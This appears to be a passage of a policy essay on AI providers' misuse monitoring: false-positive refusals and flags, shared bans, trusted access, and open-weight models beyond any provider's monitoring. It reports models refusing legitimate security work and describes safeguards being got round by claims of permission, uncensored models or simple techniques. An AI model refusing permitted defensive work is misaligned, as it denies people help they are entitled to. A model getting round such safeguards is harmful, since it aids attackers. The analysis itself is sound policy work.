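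Nobody appears to have published the real overlap between two providers' false flags. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, give a reason to expect a large overlap among security workers. They studied 2,390 requests from students who were defending live systems in a US competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

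Refusal rates varied with the subject of the work, reaching 43.8% for making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for analysing malware. Among the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, 32.7% had also been refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered request. A defender works on the same subject at every provider, so mistakes of this kind would tend to recur. But the figures do not show how often two models refused the same request, and they measure refusals by models from 2024, not flags on accounts.

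Campbell and colleagues also found that models refused 21.8% of requests in which users mentioned their authorisation or defensive role, compared with 11.6% of requests in which they did not. A model cannot check such a claim, and attackers make it too. A tester who explains their work to two providers may therefore look more suspicious to both.

### Wrongful refusals in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Fortune (2026) identifies Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much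 of the work.

The harm to Hugging Face seems to have been limited. In *The safety penalty*, a Cisco Talos essay, Bianco (2026) claims the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face does not mention a delay, and reports that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But few victims of a break-in could set up their own large model at short notice.

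Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber classifiers are not meant to block benign uses such as log analysis and incident response, so the Fable refusals were probably false positives by its own definition. If a provider counted such blocks against the account and shared the result, it would be reporting the victim of a break-in as a suspected intruder. There is no sign that this happened to Hugging Face.

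Anthropic gives its classifiers a "safety margin", deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After suspending access to Fable 5, Anthropic brought it back with a new classifier that blocked one reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

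The published figures do not include a false-positive rate for these safeguards. When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes correct triggers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two outside tests. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, to a weaker model, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Difficult technical questions are far more common in such tests than in ordinary use.

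Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch and had cut biology-related interventions by about 85% by August. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of that reduction came from a decision to let people search for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Requests for help with penetration testing and professional virology still go to a less capable model.

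Individual complaints show how these errors affect users. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had begun blocking vulnerability researchers' work that it had accepted days before. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes a more ordinary case. Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, and the safeguards then interrupted the one-line repair. People who have no trouble rarely write about it, so these accounts do not show how common the problem is. But many companies need this kind of work, and Anthropic's own rules appear to allow it in the engineer's case.

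### How one mistake can close every account

Suppose Provider A mistakes a penetration tester for an intruder, bans her and tells Provider B. B had noticed some odd requests from her but would not have acted on them alone. It takes A's ban as confirmation and bans her too. Provider C then learns that two companies have banned the same person. B's ban rests mainly on A's, and the requests B noticed were part of the same legitimate work, so the two bans are not independent findings, even though they look that way to C.

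Using the figures above, C would put the chance that the tester was malicious at 97% if it assumed that A's and B's flags were independent. The correct figure would be 6% if B had made its own judgment but its errors were correlated with A's, and still 3.5% if B had copied every flag from A. When C adds its own ban to the list, the tester's record looks even worse, although nobody has learned anything new about her.

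Automatic sharing can also greatly increase the harm from uncorrelated mistakes. Suppose five providers serve the same 2 million people, and each wrongly bans a different 200 of them. Without sharing, 1,000 people each lose one account and can still use the other four providers. If every ban applies everywhere, they each lose all five accounts.

A provider can prevent much of this by using separate thresholds for blocking a request, investigating an account and warning another company. Anthropic's safety margin may be reasonable for a single answer, since the user can usually continue with another model. The same margin could not be justified in a shared list, where a request blocked only as a precaution could help exclude someone from every provider. A company that sends a warning should also state whether it is based on the company's own evidence or passed on from another company.

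### Matching the response to the evidence

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. A response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents, multiplied by the probability that the customer is malicious, exceeds the harm it does to an innocent customer, multiplied by the probability that the customer is innocent. This gives a minimum probability:

*threshold = harm to an innocent customer ÷ (harm to an innocent customer + harm prevented)*

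Suppose a wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 10. A ban is then justified only if the probability of misuse is at least 9%, so the joint flags in the correlated example, which give a probability of 6%, would not be enough. Asking the customer for an explanation might do only 0.1 units of harm if the customer is legitimate and prevent 3 if not. The same flags would justify asking, because the required probability is only about 3%.

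If the possible harm is 10,000 units, as it might be for a biological weapon, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Anthropic has made roughly this argument for initially blocking nearly all biology. But the calculation does not justify a ban if a milder response would prevent almost as much harm.

| Remedy | Benefit to someone wrongly flagged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Graded response | The account stays open | It can still interrupt urgent work |
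| Human review | A person may notice the mistake before any penalty | Logs may not show whether a tester had permission |
| Expiry | The suspicion ends without any effort by the customer | Offenders' records disappear too |
| Appeal | The customer can supply missing facts | The customer has to know about the flag |
| Sharing evidence | The second company can check the first one's reasoning | It reveals more about the customer |
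| Trusted access | Fewer flags arise in the first place | Some honest professionals cannot qualify |

Anthropic already uses a graded response in Fable 5. When a classifier detects a risky subject, a less capable Opus model answers instead, and the user receives a notice. The user loses much less than they would from a ban, but this would not have solved Hugging Face's problem, since Fortune reports that Opus also refused much of the work.

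A provider that receives a warning from another company could respond in stages, starting with a search of its own logs. If it found something, it could ask the customer for an explanation, then restrict risky requests, and close the account only if it had strong evidence of its own. This takes longer than an automatic ban, and an offender could continue the misuse in the meantime. For an imminent threat to life, the provider could impose a temporary restriction first and review it within a day.

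### Review, expiry and appeal

If each review takes ten minutes, one provider's 10,090 flags would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The 1,065 joint flags in the correlated example would take less than 180 hours. So even a joint flag that is usually wrong can help a provider decide which cases to review first. With fewer cases, reviewers would also have time to ask customers for proof that they had permission, which they could not get by rereading the same log.

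Deleting old flags matters more as the lists grow. Suppose each provider wrongly flags a different 0.1% of its innocent customers every year and never deletes a flag. If the errors are independent, about 2 innocent people among the 2 million shared customers would be on both lists after one year. After seven years, each list would be seven times as long and the overlap 49 times as large, or about 98 people. If flags expired after 90 days, the overlap would stay below one person.

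A 90-day limit would be too short for a confirmed attacker who returns a year later. Providers could delete unconfirmed suspicions quickly and keep a finding longer if a reviewer had confirmed it and the evidence still existed. If a provider keeps a score after deleting the text behind it, as Anthropic can, the customer has very little to challenge.

Users can appeal some kinds of error. Anthropic (2026) told an applicant to its cyber programme by email that approved users can report a suspected false positive through a form, and that staff will review that block. The programme's public page gives reasons why Anthropic may reject an applicant, but does not describe a way to appeal the rejection. OpenAI has no appeal procedure for a blocked safety identifier.

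Appeals are harder after a shared warning because one company made the accusation and another may have imposed the penalty. Either company should be able to accept the appeal and pass it on, so that the customer does not have to find out which one issued the warning. Most wrongly flagged customers may never appeal. If only 5% do, 50 successful appeals could mean 1,000 mistakes.

### Sharing evidence instead of verdicts

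If a warning explains that the customer submitted malware for analysis, the recipient may see that its own flag concerns the same sample, so the warning and the flag together give it only one reason for suspicion. The recipient may also know that the customer works for an antivirus company.

A warning should also distinguish what the customer asked for from what was in the material the model read. Anthropic notes that the classifiers for its Opus 5 models check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not write can trigger them. Someone who asks about a suspicious attachment could be flagged because of what the sender wrote.

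The recipient could assess its own records before reading the sender's conclusion, to keep its judgment as independent as possible. At that stage, it would need to know which account to check, but not why. The companies could also look for different kinds of evidence. Two text classifiers will often flag the same words, while a bank's report of stolen money or a stolen payment card is less likely to wrongly implicate a penetration tester.

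These improvements require more information about the customer, which carries the same privacy risks and legal limits as prompts. A short description would often be enough, along with a note of what the sender could not establish, such as whether the work was authorised. The note could also help a reviewer give real reasons for a ban, which European rules on automated decisions may require.

### What trusted access has achieved so far

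Trusted access programmes address the correlated errors by identifying the professionals whom several providers would otherwise flag. If verification removed 800 of the 1,000 innocent people from the joint list, the share of correct flags would rise from 6% to about 25%. If four of the 80 malicious users also gained trusted status, and their requests no longer raised flags, the providers would lose about three of their 65 true joint flags.

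The published results are mostly examples. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for code that demonstrates a known software flaw. The standard model flags the request or offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. A verified defender gets the code. To test the flaw on a live website, a customer needs the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group. OpenAI says verified defenders are refused less often but does not say by how much.

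In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton reports that Anthropic approved Helton's application after a few days, and that the remaining restrictions did not reliably stop prohibited requests. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it shows why providers should count both misuse by trusted users and the refusals those users avoid. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published both figures.

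Trusted access may also miss some of the people who need it most. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its cyber programme within seven business days, which is too slow for a company during a break-in. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, and an organisation must apply again to test a customer's systems. Freelancers can get only the lowest tier, and Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

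Anthropic's access programme for life scientists, developed with the US government, is at an earlier stage and has enrolled its first participants. Other professional biologists still have to use the company's Opus models. Anthropic has not yet reported how the programme affects refusals or misuse.

Trusted status could also help at a second provider. With a malware analyst's consent, one company could confirm to another that it had verified the analyst's employer and scope of work. The second company would still have to investigate signs of a stolen account, but it would know about an innocent explanation before deciding whether to ban the analyst. Customers have good reason to want companies to share this information, unlike a warning.

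## Open-weight models that no provider monitors

A malware analyst wrongly banned by two providers can still download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. A real intruder can do the same, and no AI provider would have logs of either person's use of the model.

### Local and hosted use

An open-weight model is downloaded as a set of files containing its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Once a person loads the files into software that does the calculations, the model works even offline. The developer therefore has no account to match with another company's and no prompts to keep or freeze.

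The developer can't recall the model either. When people misuse Claude, Anthropic can adjust its classifiers, ban accounts or take a model offline, but the developer of an open-weight model can delete only its own copy. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent, and adds that people with the files can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Honest users who run the model themselves also benefit, because nobody can change or discontinue it and their data never leaves their own systems.

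The strongest open-weight models need a lot of memory, so not everyone who uses one runs it at home. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, even the Flash version of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has 320 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a gaming graphics card. The blogger jyn estimates that hardware for a GLM flash model costs $5,000 to $15,000. Many people rent instead, and what they rent determines what an outside company can see.

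| How someone runs the model | Who handles the prompts | What an outside company could do |
|---|---|---|
| On their own hardware | Only the user | Nothing |
| On a rented server, with their own software | The user. The server company normally doesn't read them | Verify the customer and see how much computing they use |
| Through a hosting company's API | The hosting company | Keep logs, look for misuse, ban accounts and warn other providers |

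A company that hosts an open-weight model behind an API could monitor its customers' use just as OpenAI does. But many companies can host the same model, so a customer who loses an account with one can use it through another.

### How far open models trail

Monitoring closed models matters most for abilities that open models don't yet have. Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a test, finding the first closed model that scored as well, and counting the months between the two releases.

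Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many kinds of test. AISI reported in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months for the open models it had tested through most of 2025.

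Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October) gives the newest estimate, which is for Zhipu's August model, GLM-5.3. The safety research firm Lyptus had earlier calculated a lag of 5.7 months on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
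| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind since July. All four estimates also compare models at the same level of ability, which can understate how far open models trail the best closed model. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

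Some results suggest almost no lag between open-weight and closed models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. However, a model may partly remember such flaws from its training. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in a different flaw-finding test, by the security company Irregular, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code.

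Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

### An ability from September 2026

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

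With a four-month lag, an open-weight model would be able to do this around January 2027. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking, which would move the date to March or April. That estimate is probably the better guide because the ability in question is hacking. AISI published the result on 1 December, so an organisation that first heard of the danger then would have roughly one to four months to prepare.

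These dates are rough because the lag is based on past releases, and the next one may not follow the pattern. AISI warns that its July figures don't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models made in the spring. The test was also easier than a real break-in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security staff were there to respond, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

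### What monitoring gains when offenders can switch

Until open-weight models catch up with closed ones, anyone who wants the newest abilities has to use a model whose provider can monitor for misuse. Without monitoring, a criminal could use those abilities from the day the closed model came out, so the delay before open models caught up would protect nobody.

How much harm monitoring prevents depends on how much harm offenders can still do with an open model. Suppose 100 offenders would each do one unit of harm with a closed model. Monitoring makes 25 of them switch to an open model in advance and catches 30 of the other 75, and those 30 then switch too. If the open model lets each of these 55 offenders do only half as much harm, they cause 27.5 units instead of 55, and the total falls from 100 to 72.5. If the open model is just as useful to them, the total stays at 100.

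In this example, monitoring helps only by making offenders use a worse tool, so it hasn't failed just because some of them switch. But if an open model that never refuses were more useful to them than the closed one, monitoring would increase the harm. The example also leaves out the value of the provider's records, which can help it warn victims or give evidence to the police, and which it loses when an offender leaves.

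### Does monitoring drive people to open models?

Critics argue that monitoring mainly burdens honest users, since the people it is meant to catch can move to open models. Several known cases support this argument. Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to help them investigate a break-in. The surveillance platform in Mali kept running on local models after Anthropic banned the consultant behind it. When one model refused an operator's request in the Cisco Talos study, the operator switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) quotes a security consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

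However, Talos also found that most of the actors it studied got what they wanted from the first model with little effort, often just by claiming to have permission. They had no reason to switch, so the study can't show how many people would do so if safeguards were stricter. It would also tend to miss those who had already switched, because the logs it describes came mainly from tools that connect to models in the cloud.

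Price is another reason people choose open models. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The difference may have grown since then. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian report on tests by the company Vals, puts the cost of a simulated attack at $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

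People also leave closed models because they fear losing access to them. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes an opportunity for Zhipu after the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. Customers would have lost the model even if Anthropic had monitored nothing. Relaxing the safeguards might keep some honest security workers on closed models, but it wouldn't remove these other reasons for leaving.

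### Do serious attacks need the strongest models?

Supporters of monitoring reply that the hardest steps still need the strongest models. Tests of hacking skill mostly support this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and the UK's AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

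The known cases support the claim less well, because many of them involved work that older models could do. The attacker in the Mexican break-in used GPT-4.1 to process the stolen data. GPT-4.1 scores 137.6 on Epoch AI's general index, while DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released weeks before the attack began, scores 146.5. The index doesn't measure this task, but the attacker could probably have processed the data with a model that nobody monitored. Writing messages for a romance scam doesn't require the strongest model either.

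In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objects more broadly that no single difficult task holds back most cybercrime, so a private model that helps with many ordinary tasks could change it a great deal. The FortiGate attacker fits this description, having compromised hundreds of poorly defended devices and given up on harder targets. The lag offers little protection against criminals like this. It matters much more for companies with good defences, which perhaps only the newest models could break into.

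Even then, the provider of the strongest model may not recognise its part in the attack. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two models together can enable misuse that neither enables alone. If one of them runs on the offender's own computer, providers cannot recover the record of its use through any agreement with each other.

### Does large-scale misuse need rented hardware?

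Some projects use open models on a scale that requires renting computers, which gives the rental company a chance to notice, but fewer do than one might expect. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could carry out advanced attack work with about $1,000 of computing.

The dating-app studio gives an idea of how much computing a large fraud would need. If each of its 25,000 targets received 20 messages a day, of 50 tokens each, the model would have to write 25 million tokens a day, or about 290 a second. One well-equipped server could probably manage that, and the studio could have bought one.

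If an offender rents a server, identity checks on cloud customers, like those in an abandoned American proposal, might help the police find them after an attack. The checks would be much less useful for spotting an attack in advance, because a busy server looks much the same whether it is running a scam or a customer service chatbot.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an attacker used an open-weight model. Axios mentions research by the security firm Dream that found "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model carry out tasks, and open-source agents can also be connected to closed models.

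### What defenders can do with the delay

The case for delay depends on what defenders do with the extra time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before criminals had a comparable model. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which chose to give these organisations early access, and their figure does not show how many of the flaws were fixed. jyn thinks the hard part is getting the fixes to users.

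Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models like it "have now arrived", giving GLM-5.3 as their example. Open-weight models may not have quite caught up, because on Epoch AI's measure GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders adapt faster. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. If Papadatos is right, a few months' delay helps a software company that can issue a fix within days much more than a hospital that needs a year to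 replace old equipment.

### What hosts, repositories and developers could add

Hosting companies could do the most, because they handle prompts. They could keep logs for a limited time, join the schemes through which providers share warnings, and verify customers who want to use the strongest models for security work. But nobody can make all of them do so by contract. Amazon reviews flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic requires it, but Zhipu released GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host the model without agreeing to monitor it. Only a law could impose these duties on every host, and it would not apply to people who run the model themselves.

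A model repository, a website from which people download models, can do less about misuse. Hugging Face already lets developers approve people before they can download a model, and it could remove versions altered to never refuse requests. These measures would deter casual users, but a single approved person could post a copy elsewhere. A repository also records who downloaded a model but not what they did with it, and most of the names would belong to researchers, businesses and hobbyists.

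A developer has the most control before it releases a model's weights. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training is certain to come with the weights.

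The training does not seem to offer much protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for a competitor, but Irregular's results were similar. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

A longer wait would give defenders more time, but only until another developer released an equally capable model. If Zhipu had held GLM-5.3 back for six months, people would have had to use weaker open models such as Kimi K3 for some or all of that time. Developers would achieve more by agreeing on a common delay for models with dangerous abilities. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open models, and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies.
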